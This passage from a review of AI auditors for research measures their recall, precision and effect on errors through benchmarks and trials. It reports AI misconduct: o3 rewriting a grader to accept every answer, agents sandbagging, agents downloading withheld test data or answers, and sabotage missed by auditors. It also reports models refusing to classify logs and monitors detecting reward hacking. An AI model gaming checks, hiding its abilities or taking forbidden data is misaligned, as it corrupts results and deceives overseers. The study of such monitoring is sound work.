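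ARIS can pause after every review so that a person can approve the proposed fixes, change them or end the loop. This option is off by default, and turning it on would make an overnight run wait until morning. A sensible compromise would be to pause only if the next step is expensive or would change the paper's main claim.

Some decisions should go to a person before the loop has used up its rounds. Vats and colleagues' agent could rarely repair a weak idea, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents kept working on directions they should have abandoned. If the auditor's main objection is that the question isn't worth asking, three more rounds of revision will mostly delay the decision to stop.

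## How well auditors detect errors, and how often they raise false alarms

The chemistry project could not show how many errors its auditor missed. Measuring that requires a separate test on work whose errors someone can establish independently.

### Ways to test an auditor

Planted errors give the clearest measure of recall, but the result depends on which errors the tester plants. A wrong sign in an equation is usually easier to find than an unsuitable comparison group, so a test made up mostly of wrong signs will overstate recall.

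A tester can also give the producer an opportunity to make an error. For example, if the producer is an AI agent, the tester might leave the test answers in a folder that the agent can open, and have a script record whether the agent uses them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites an argument for doing this, which is that inspecting runs afterwards is unreliable. This approach works only for faults that a script can recognise.

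Another method is to give the auditor ordinary work, where any errors are real, and ask the authors or other experts to judge each finding. This measures precision but not recall, since nobody knows which errors both the auditor and the experts missed. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that 35% of 733 surveyed researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, said that Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts. That is a useful number of real errors, but it doesn't show how many the tool missed or how many false alarms the researchers had to read.

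The people or models that judge the findings can also be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used two language models to label the agents' runs, and the models agreed on 93.6% of them. It also compared the labels with human judgements on a small set of mostly difficult runs. The two models agreed on 23 of these, but their label matched the human one in only 18 of the 23. Agreement between the models therefore didn't guarantee that a label was correct, though they were probably more accurate on ordinary runs.

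A standard reference can be wrong. Qazinform reports that the chemist Sebastian Pios's AI model kept predicting boiling points that disagreed with a widely used database. He first assumed that the model was wrong, then checked the original literature and found the errors in the database. A test that used the database as its answer key would have counted the model's correct answers as mistakes.

Finally, a tester can rerun the work. A successful rerun confirms that the reported number follows from the code and data, but a failed one is harder to interpret.

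Any of these tests also needs sound items, because a ranking by recall alone would put an auditor that flags everything first.

### When most claims are sound

Suppose an auditor with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. It finds 45 of the errors but also flags 95 of the 950 sound claims. Only 45 of its 140 findings are real errors, a precision of 32%.

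In general,

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*),

where *π* is the share of claims that are wrong, *R* is recall and *F* is the false alarm rate. Changing one number at a time shows which matters most here.

| Case, for 1,000 claims | Errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong, recall 90%, false alarm rate 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Recall rises to 99% | 49.5 | 95 | 34% |
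| False alarm rate falls to 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 500 claims are wrong instead of 50 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Better recall barely changes precision, because nearly all the false findings come from the large number of sound claims. The last row resembles Queen and colleagues' test of DiscoveryAgent, in which half the claims were false.

An auditor with a precision of 32% can still be worth using. A person who checks its 140 findings will reach 45 of the 50 errors without reading the other 860 claims. Whether that is a good use of their time depends on the stakes. In a post on AI code review, OpenAI gives the value of reporting a possible bug as

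*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(human verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm),

where *P* is a probability and *C* a cost or saving. Suppose a finding takes 15 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another half an hour. At a precision of 32%, if a correct finding saves three hours, each finding is worth about 22 minutes on average. If a correct finding saves only one hour, each finding loses about 16 minutes.

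OpenAI tuned its code reviewer primarily to avoid noise, and to find more bugs only where this didn't make it less reliable. Research audits may need a different balance. Catching an error that overturns a paper's main conclusion would justify many false alarms, because such an error can waste months of other researchers' time, but catching a mislabelled axis would justify very few.

### The CRED benchmark

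The highest recall reported for an auditor of research papers comes from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in policy evaluations, which are studies that estimate the effect of a measure such as a tax, subsidy or law. They needed such a system because their Autonomous Policy Evaluation project generated 1,000 empirical papers between January and April 2026, and paying skilled people to review them all would have cost too much.

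The codebook CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) classifies the errors that a policy evaluation could contain. A hypothetical paper illustrates what an auditor should check. It claims to use data from the US Census Bureau and a two-way fixed effects regression, which removes stable differences between places and changes common to all of them. It reports an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these statements is either true or false, so a reliable auditor should detect a false one every time.

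The results published in September 2026 use version 0.92 of the codebook. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim it covers every error, and they expect to revise it, as doctors revise the International Classification of Diseases.

The benchmark scores each auditor by its recall on errors from the codebook. It covers 80 configurations, which can differ in the model, the software around it and the settings. The main test uses papers with one known error each. Another test, run on 18 configurations, uses papers with two errors each, and another, run on ten, checks whether repeated runs give the same result.

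| Period | Best recall | Errors missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, first reasoning models | about 30% | about 70 |
| February 2026 | about 83% | about 17 |
| July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% | 1 |

If 1,000 papers contained one such error each, the best auditor of February would have missed about 170 of them and the best of July about 10. An improvement this large makes results from 2025 models a poor guide to what current auditors can find. However, the July auditor's 99% detection rate may not hold for other kinds of work. In Song's experiment with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, no single review found even half of the errors planted in short pieces of code and text, so detection rates also depend heavily on the type of work and the scoring.

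Recall falls when a paper contains more than one error. An auditor may search the rest of a paper less thoroughly once it has found a serious error, although there could be other explanations. Unreliable papers often contain more than one error, so recall on single errors is probably close to a best case. The test with two errors did not yet include all of the newest models.

The 99% recall is also limited to errors that the codebook covers. If the codebook covered 80% of the errors in a set of papers, and the auditor found 99% of those but no others, overall recall would be 79%. Missing a hidden constraint that the economists had not thought to classify would not lower the benchmark score.

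Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assessed precision separately by having an expert judge the findings of Codex 5.5 at its high setting, which had the best recall when they selected it. The precision result therefore applies to a different model from the one with 99% recall. A newer model that finds more errors may raise more or fewer false alarms, so its precision needs its own test.

Auditors can also report how confident they are in a verdict. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, 95% of the verdicts given with 95% confidence are right. A team could then send only the uncertain cases to a person. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too poorly calibrated for this, so a team can't yet use them to decide which verdicts need no human review, even if the auditor has very high recall.

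Automated checking has meanwhile become much cheaper. The lowest price for 50% recall fell roughly 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price for 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Groups made up largely of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were highly cost-effective. Once scans cost very little, the main burden of an audit will be the time people spend checking the findings, which depends on the scan's precision.

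By September, automated scans of all 1,000 papers were complete, and the researchers were still analysing the results. These papers have no answer key, so the number of findings won't be the number of errors. A rough estimate is

errors ≈ findings × precision / recall.

Suppose the scan produced 3,000 findings with a recall of 60%. The papers would then contain about 4,000 errors if the scan's precision were 80%, but about 2,000 if it were 40%.

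### CrossAudit's planted-error trial

Dong and Chen's trial shows that an auditor can find nearly all the errors and still fail to separate good work from bad. They used a program to generate 30 small pieces of research in CrossAudit's format. Ten were clean, and the other 20 contained 43 planted errors of ten kinds. They classed four of these kinds as ones a script could check for and six as needing a reader.

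Three auditors checked all 30 pieces against the same rulebook: a set of scripted checks, Claude in a fresh session for each piece, and GPT-5.1.

| Measure | Scripts | Claude | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, lenient score (of 43) | 17 | 38 | 41 |
| Expected by chance | 4.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
| Planted errors found, strict score (of 43) | 17 | 38 | 37 |
| Expected by chance | 4.2 | 16.3 | 24.4 |
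| Blocking findings on the 10 clean pieces | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Correct verdicts (of 30) | 25 | 30 | 20 |

The strict score requires both the right rule and the right location, but the two can come from different findings, so the score still overstates how precisely an auditor identified each error.

GPT-5.1 had the highest lenient recall, at 95%, but it blocked all 30 pieces of work, including the ten clean ones. It therefore got 20 of the 30 verdicts right, the same score as a program that always returned "blocked".

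GPT-5.1 made 113 findings and Claude 63, and an auditor that makes more findings will match more planted errors by chance. To estimate how many, Dong and Chen shuffled the lists of planted errors among the pieces of work 2,000 times, leaving each auditor's findings unchanged. GPT-5.1's findings still matched an average of 31.8 of the 43 errors by chance, so most of its apparent success could come from the number and type of its findings.

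Dong and Chen then calculated how much of the possible improvement over chance each auditor achieved:

(found − chance) / (43 − chance).

This gives 0.81 for Claude and 0.68 for GPT-5.1 on the strict score. But the trial is too small to show that either model is the better auditor. GPT-5.1's lead of three errors on the lenient score has a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 8, and Claude's lead of one error on the strict score is just as uncertain. The two models also ran in different software with different sampling settings.

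Many of GPT-5.1's false alarms may have come from a badly written rule. The rule required a unit and a source for "each numeric entry", but the generated work included entries recording whether a calculation had converged, and some of these had units but no sources. GPT-5.1 applied the wording literally, while Claude followed the rule's apparent intent and let these entries pass. Dong and Chen kept no log of a finding-by-finding review, so nobody can say how many of the 26 blocking findings were justified under the rule as written. They later narrowed the rule.

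Clearer instructions might prevent some false alarms of this kind. NIST, the US standards agency, found that models reviewing agent transcripts performed best when their instructions included examples of what to flag and what to leave alone.

Claude passed all ten clean pieces, but ten is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. An auditor that wrongly blocks clean work at that rate would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing all ten. Claude also left five advisory notes on the clean pieces, which someone would have to read. The instructions named the families of planted errors, a hint that an auditor of real research would not get.

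Dong and Chen intended to run the trial blind, but the answer key was public from the day they registered the trial. They had meant to publish only a digital fingerprint of the key, so that they could later prove they had not altered it, but the rule that should have excluded the key file contained the wrong path. An agent from another vendor found the mistake when they had it audit their repository. Anyone could also have worked out the key from the public program that generated the errors.

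The audit also found that Dong and Chen had widened the scoring rules after seeing the outputs. They had first credited Claude with finding all 43 errors, but under the original rules it scored 38. They accepted all of the audit's findings, withdrew the claim of blinding and now describe the results as exploratory. The audit is itself a small example of an auditor finding errors that authors then confirmed. It shows that an AI auditor can find serious faults in a real evaluation, but not how many others it missed.

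### Auditors of agent logs

Other researchers have tested auditors on reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system for solving a programming problem. The model's code shared a software library with the grader, and the model used this to alter the scoring function so that it accepted every answer. In a research project, this could produce a perfect result for a method that doesn't work.

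Hall and Thompson tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, as auditors on agent logs from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. Human reviewers had labelled some of the logs for misbehaviour. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities. Most of the sandbagging was artificial: researchers had told a model to underperform, then edited that instruction out of its reasoning. Recall could be different for spontaneous sandbagging.

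Two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have prevented the refusals, but they kept METR's original wording to keep the results comparable. A team using such a model should record a refusal as a missing audit, because otherwise an unaudited log could be counted as clean.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, which appears to describe the same study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. At a 5% false alarm rate, 3,000 false alarms would come from 60,000 honest logs, so only 3% or 4% of all logs would contain misbehaviour.

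Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors don't look suitable where someone must catch nearly every case, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such an estimate doesn't require anyone to know which findings are correct. If *q* is the share of logs that an auditor flags, the share that really contain misbehaviour is

*π* = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

If an auditor with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 8% of the logs, about 4% of the logs contain misbehaviour. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If that rate is actually 4%, then 5.3% of the logs contain misbehaviour. A team should therefore check a random sample of its own logs by hand before relying on rates from a benchmark.

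False alarm rates also vary widely between models. In *RH-Detect* (2026), another test of reward-hacking detectors, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest examples, Qwen 3.5 Flash 3.5% and GPT-5 Nano 35.3%. With 950 sound claims, as in the example above, the lowest of these rates would produce about 21 false alarms and the highest about 335. All three models used the same cut-off score, and a higher cut-off would reduce GPT-5 Nano's false alarms but also lower its recall somewhat.

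*RH-Detect* combines examples from several sources, which can make detectors look better than they are. If the obvious cheating comes mostly from one source and the obviously honest work from another, a detector can do well overall while struggling to tell cheating from honest work within either source. Planting errors in copies of the work used for the clean items avoids much of this problem.

Honest failures are harder for an auditor to judge than honest successes, because an agent that tries everything, gets nowhere and submits a strange result may look much like one that cheated. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counted false alarms separately for the two groups, and set a 20% limit on false alarms for honest failures before evaluating its monitors. It found that a more capable monitor was better at separating reward hacking from honest failure. This distinction matters in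 research because an accurately reported negative result is legitimate, and an auditor that treats failure as suspicious would push producers towards positive results.

Hall and Thompson recount METR's inquiry into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence and warned that the models may have made errors it had not caught. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This gives some support to Dong and Chen's decision to withhold the producer's reasoning from the auditor, although METR needed to read the agents' messages to investigate what they had done.

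*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that both human and AI auditors miss many faults that an agent introduced deliberately.

### Published papers and failed reruns

Researchers have also begun using AI to audit published papers in bulk. Qazinform reports that a study led by Stanford University researchers used an AI tool to look for objective errors in NeurIPS papers, including mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures. The average number it found per paper rose 55%, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

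These averages depend on the tool's precision and recall. If 80% of its findings were correct in both years, it found 3.0 real errors per paper in 2021 and 4.7 in 2025, and the increase is still 55%. But if precision was 90% on the older papers and 70% on the newer ones, perhaps because the newer ones used methods less common in the model's training data, the real errors found rose only about 21%, from 3.4 to 4.1 per paper. A change in recall could distort the trend in the same way. A claim about the trend would require experts to check a sample of findings from each year.

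An error count doesn't show how much the errors matter either. A wrong subscript in an appendix and a mistake that invalidates the main result each count as one. Still, if the estimate of several errors per paper is roughly right, auditors will rarely see a paper with only one error, like the papers in CRED's main test.

Qazinform also describes an attempt by SAI Labs to rerun experiments from the 168 ICML 2026 papers accepted for oral presentation, a small share of submissions. AI agents extracted the main claims, downloaded the supporting materials, reran the experiments where possible and compared the results. The agents could test at least five claims in 92 of the papers.

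| Result among the 92 papers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reproduced more than two claims | 34 | 37% |
| Agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims | 8 | 9% |

The other 91% may still be reliable. A failure may come from a missing file or a different set-up, as in Meng and colleagues' reruns of AutoResearchClaw's papers. The agent may also have too little computing power or misunderstand what the authors measured.

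Suppose 90% of the claims in these papers are correct, but an agent reproduces a correct claim only half the time. It would then reproduce about 45% of all claims. It would also reproduce 45% if only 60% of the claims were correct and it reproduced three in four of those. The overall success rate alone therefore can't show whether the papers are mostly sound or have serious problems.

A rerun can fail because of a problem in the paper or in the rerun itself. To tell these apart, the researchers could give the agent claims that other people have already reproduced and measure how often it succeeds. They could also ask the original authors to examine a random sample of the failures. Without such a check, a failed rerun is best treated as an unresolved finding. The audit report should give the failed command, the error message and the difference between the original and rerun results, so that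 the authors can find the source of the problem.

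## Whether auditing leaves fewer errors in the finished research

The best auditors now find most of the planted errors in some tests, but finding an error doesn't remove it. The producer may ignore the finding, repair it badly or break something else in the process. The number of errors in the finished paper is

errors left = *E*(1 − *dc*) + *n*,

where *E* is the number of errors before the audit, *d* is the share that the auditor detects, *c* is the share of detected errors that the producer repairs correctly, and *n* is the number of new errors that the revision introduces. Suppose a draft contains 10 errors and the auditor finds 90% of them. If the producer correctly repairs 60% of those and introduces one new error, the finished paper will contain an average of 5.6 errors.

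| Case, starting from 10 errors | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Recall 90%, 60% repaired correctly, 1 new error | 5.6 |
| Recall rises to 99% | 5.1 |
| Correct repairs rise to 90% | 2.9 |
| No new errors | 4.6 |
| 6 new errors | 10.6 |

In this example, a nearly perfect auditor would remove only half an error more per paper, while better repairs would remove almost three more. The audit makes the paper worse if the revision introduces more than 5.4 new errors. False alarms add to these new errors when the producer "corrects" a sound claim.

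The share of correct repairs is much less studied than recall. *To Err Is Human* (2025) provides a rough value. It used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published machine-learning papers, and the checker could propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. At that rate, 4.2 errors would remain in the example. But someone still has to put each fix into the paper and update everything that depends on it.

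If recall, repair and the number of new errors stayed the same, a second audit of the revised draft would leave 3.6 errors and a third would leave 2.6. Further audits would never bring the number below *n*/*dc*, or about 1.9, because each revision adds an error. Real progress would probably be slower. The errors that survive the first audit are the ones the auditor tends to miss, so its recall should fall with each round.

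### Human reviewers with an audit agent

Queen and colleagues ran a small randomised trial to test whether an audit agent helps people find errors. They took an unfinished DiscoveryAgent project on proteins and generated a paper from its record. Language models then suggested 75 ways to misrepresent the work. The researchers discarded the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could reasonably find in the time allowed, which left 36 errors to plant in the paper.

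Eight machine-learning researchers were randomly assigned to two groups of four. Everyone received the same paper and code and had a self-timed hour to list errors as they would in a conference review. One group could search the code by keyword but could not use AI tools. The other also received the project's checkpoints and an audit agent that could answer questions about all of these files.

| Result | Paper and code | Audit agent and checkpoints |
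|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (5%) | 14 of 33 (42%) |

A language model matched the findings to the planted errors without knowing which group had reported them. It did this five times and gave the same answer every time for 53 of the 54 findings.

The group with the audit agent found 14 times as many planted errors per person as the other group, which found only one. If the other group had found two, the ratio would have been seven. With four people per group, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.03 even if everyone in one group beat everyone in the other. The trial therefore supports a large benefit, but it is too small to estimate the size of that benefit reliably.

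It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI assistant and how much from the fuller record, because one group had both and the other had neither. A third group, with the code and an ordinary coding agent but no checkpoints, would have helped to separate the two. Today's reviewers can usually use such an agent, so that group would also have been a more realistic comparison than people who had to search unfamiliar code by hand.

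Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found only about a tenth of the 36 planted errors, so 32.5 would have remained in the paper if the producer had repaired everything that reviewer reported. The four reviewers together found at most 14 different errors. Recall might be higher in an ordinary review, because these reviewers had only an hour and the researchers had deliberately removed the easy errors. Some of the findings that matched no planted error may also have been real errors.

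The sessions also show that people can catch the auditor's mistakes. In one session, the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency, and the participant challenged it with evidence from a figure. The agent then distinguished the two quantities it had confused and withdrew the finding. A producer that acted on the original finding might have changed a correct number.

### A data leak and a rerun

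The trial covered only detection, but Queen and colleagues also describe an error that they followed until it was repaired. DiscoveryAgent had to predict how changes to a protein's building blocks affect its function. The researchers had withheld the test data and told the system not to look for it. An audit agent noticed that the project was using stored predictions, traced them to a download of the test data, and identified the round of research in which it happened.

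Later choices could have depended on the leaked data, so correcting the reported score would not have been enough. The researchers blocked known sources of the test data, isolated the system's files more strictly, and reran the project from its state at the end of the fifth round. Later audits found no further access to the test data. The model from the rerun ranked third of 113 methods on the test.

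The repair took much less work because the checkpoints let the researchers keep the first five rounds. Without them, the researchers would have had to start again or judge which later results the leak had affected. The block still covers only a list of known sources, so a copy of the data elsewhere could cause the same problem. The team also used its own audit agents to confirm the repair, and an independent check would be more convincing.

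One of the competing systems, Kosmos, had also retrieved test answers from the internet, so the researchers excluded its result from the comparison. This also keeps an error out of the finished paper, but it means losing the result.

In both cases, the errors arose naturally and the researchers acted on them. These cases show that an audit can prevent a false result, but not how often it does. Dong and Chen's chemistry project has the same limitation, because it closed 20 of its 23 findings but had no control group.

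### A community of 936 agents

A much larger record of agents checking research appeared in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a preprint by a team led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for sharing and discussing preprints. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. People chose the broad topics and set the budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. The agents reviewed each other's work and exchanged around 9,500 messages.

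Some agents corrected themselves without waiting for a review. Maier counts 32 such corrections by 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents, all in public before the paper appeared and often within hours of the original announcement. Times Higher Education quotes one that began, "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". These corrections probably kept some errors out of the papers. But nobody knows how many other claims needed correcting, so the count doesn't measure how well self-correction works. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, most papers failed on integrity after agents had checked their own work.

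The community also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Maier reports that when agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is encouraging, given how often Alfaqeeh and colleagues found misattributed numbers, but there was no comparison with papers written without a ledger.

Accurate numbers did not prevent false conclusions. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed, but a study with too little data can also miss a real effect. In another case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger would still link every point on that plot to a genuine output file.

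### Criticisms tested by running code

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text. When the service was interrupted, the editor had a reason to try something else.

While the referees were unavailable, the editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each. In one, a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt supplied the functions that the model was meant to discover. In the third, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

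Another agent saw the editor's warning and audited its own submission. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant. According to Times Higher Education, the preprint concludes that running code and data exposed flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

The text-only referees had another weakness, which matters more for repair. When the journal gave them 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. In a revision loop, such a referee would keep sending back sound work, and a producer could learn to get papers accepted by leaving out the disclosure.

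A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the paper's headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

A producer that rewrote its conclusion after every major criticism would have done so unnecessarily about half the time. One that ignored the minor criticisms would have kept 24 conclusions that failed the test. Testing each criticism before revising the paper reduces both risks, and in computational research this may take only a short script. But the scripts can also be wrong, and several criticisms may concern the same paper, so the table doesn't give the share of papers with false conclusions.

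The preprint also compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on iXBT, gives average scores for experimental rigour of 9.02 out of 10 for the agents and 7.00 for the human authors. These scores are weak evidence about errors, because the two AI judges read only the text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups that the team tested failed a simple check with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The replication process may have improved the first laboratory's papers, but the laboratories also differed in other ways.

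The preprint had not gone through peer review when Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* covered it, and the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened. The archive of papers, code, data and reviews is public, so independent experts could count the errors remaining in a random sample.

### Authors who received AI feedback

The largest body of evidence on what authors do with AI findings comes from a survey about Google's Paper Assistant Tool. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool divides a paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and combines the results into one report. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, authors could submit a manuscript to the tool once and use the report to revise it. The conference's reviewers never saw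 the reports.

The published results include 733 authors. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that, among authors whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had identified significant gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Qazinform's account suggests that this figure covers a broader group. Among authors with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments.

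These answers are more informative than a satisfaction score because they describe work that authors did in response. An author who spends hours repairing a proof probably believes the fault was real. But the survey didn't include an expert comparison of the drafts with the submitted papers, so it can't show whether the repairs were correct or what other errors remained.

The authors who responded may also have been unrepresentative. The tool reviewed about 4,500 papers for ICML, so 733 responses are roughly 16% of that total. If theory authors were as likely to respond as everyone else and, in the extreme case, no nonrespondent had found a significant gap, the true share would be about 6% instead of 35%. The two published accounts also disagree on details. The retrospective reports 869 responses and says that 73.3% found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the paper reports 90.7%.

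Only 64.8% of the ICML respondents described the feedback as mostly or entirely grounded in fact. At STOC, a theoretical computer science conference that had tried an earlier version of the tool, the figure was 55.8%. One of the most common complaints was that the tool had wrongly marked a proof or argument as incorrect. Experts who know their own proof can usually reject such a finding, but an AI producer might rewrite a correct proof in response.

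Repairs can also be large enough to introduce new errors. One author told Jayaram and colleagues that the tool had found a simple bug the team had missed for months. Fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages of technical content. The tool ran only once on each manuscript, so it never checked the new pages.

Jayaram and colleagues also tested a later version of the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers whose authors had retracted or corrected them. It found 26 of the 29 known errors, compared with 16 for a single request to the same model. The researchers conclude that nearly all the authors would have caught their errors with the tool. This assumes that the authors would have recognised the right finding in a long report and acted on it. They might well have, but the test measured only how many of the known errors the tool found.

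The tool works by reading the manuscript, so it is best suited to finding faults such as broken proofs or missing comparisons. *PaperDoctor* (2026) presents a system that gives feedback before submission and also rebuilds and reruns selected experiments, starting with those that matter most to the paper's claims. The agents' journal gives some reason to expect that rerunning experiments will catch more errors. It will also cost more, so the audit's quality will depend partly on which experiments are rerun.

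### Comparisons with and without a reviewer

An ablation can test whether a built-in reviewer matters by running the same pipeline with and without it. Two of the studies described earlier ran similar tests. When Yu and colleagues removed ABE-Ralph's checks one at a time, the quality score fell by 0.7 to 5.5 points. Vats and colleagues' agent improved papers less when it revised without reviews. Neither study had experts count the errors left in the finished work.

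DiscoveryAgent has a reviewer that critiques the novelty, rigour and direction of the work at regular intervals. Queen and colleagues say they did not run comprehensive ablations because of the cost, but they compared the whole system with the ordinary coding agent from their audit test.

| Task | DiscoveryAgent | Coding agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying variable stars (balanced accuracy) | 86.2% | 84.1% | Statistically significant |
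| Predicting the effects of protein changes (median rank correlation) | 0.531 | 0.530 | Not detectable |

DiscoveryAgent also divides up the work and stores earlier results differently, so the reviewer may have contributed nothing to the gain on the star task. The null result on proteins doesn't show that the reviewer was useless, because a reviewer could prevent a false claim in the report without making the model more accurate.

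With a scientist choosing the hypotheses and consulting the audit agent, the system scored 0.551 on the protein task and beat its autonomous version on 134 of 217 data sets. But this version also used a stronger model to write its code for most of the project, so Queen and colleagues don't attribute the whole gain to the scientist.

Randomised trials can be much larger than these comparisons. *PaperMentor* (2026), which describes a writing tutor for research papers, cites a randomised study by Thakkar and colleagues of AI feedback on 20,000 reviews for the 2025 ICLR conference. The study tested whether feedback improves reviews. Better reviews could reduce errors in papers, but only if reviewers identify the errors and authors repair them.

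### The missing experiment

A decisive trial would start with a set of research questions and let the same producer write a draft paper on each. It would then copy every project, with all its files, into three groups:

- No audit: the producer continues to improve the paper in any way it chooses.
- Self-review: the producer looks for errors in its own work and repairs them.
- Independent audit: a separate auditor looks for errors, and the producer repairs them.

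Starting all three groups from identical drafts prevents a lucky or unlucky first run from favouring one group. The groups should also have the same amount of computation for everything that follows, including repairs. Otherwise an audited paper might be better only because the system spent longer on it. Under this limit, an auditor that reruns many experiments would leave less computation for repairs, and the trial ought to reflect that.

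This design tests an audit of a finished draft. To test audits throughout a project, as in CrossAudit, the researchers would have to assign the groups before the work begins. The runs would then vary more, so the trial would need more questions.

Experts would examine the final papers, code and data without knowing which group they came from. The organisers would have to remove audit reports and any messages that mention them, and could also ask the experts to guess the group. If the guesses are right much more than a third of the time, the experts can probably recognise an audited paper, which may affect their judgement.

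The errors would be natural, so there would be no answer key. Two experts who work separately can still estimate how many errors they both missed. If they find *a* and *b* errors, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab* / *m*.

For example, if one expert finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain undetected. The formula assumes that the experts miss errors independently. If both tend to overlook the same kind of error, the true total is higher. This bias could exaggerate the benefit of an audit, because if the auditor removes mostly the errors that experts also find easily, a larger share of the errors left in the audited papers will be ones that both experts miss.

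The experts should rate the severity of each error. They should also count the sound claims that remain, because a producer can reduce errors by deleting everything the auditor questions, even the sound claims. Comparing each paper with its original draft would show which errors the producer repaired and which are new, giving direct estimates of *c* and *n*.

The trial need not be very large. If an independent audit leaves two fewer errors per paper than self-review, and this difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of four, about 34 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If two experts each spent four hours on each of three versions of every paper, the assessment would take about 820 hours. Detecting a difference of one error would require almost four times as many questions. Under the same assumptions, Yang and colleagues' proposed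 comparison, with a minimum of 12 drafts, could reliably detect only a difference of about three and a half errors per paper or more.

Conferences could run a simpler version on papers by human authors. ICLR is offering Google's tool to people who submit papers. If more people applied than there were places, ICLR could choose at random who receives a report, then have experts check a sample of submissions from both groups. The analysis would have to keep each paper in its original group even if its authors never opened the report, because authors who use it may be more careful to begin with. Some authors in the group without reports would use other AI tools, as one ICML author had done before trying Google's, so the trial would measure what Google's tool adds to the checks authors already make.
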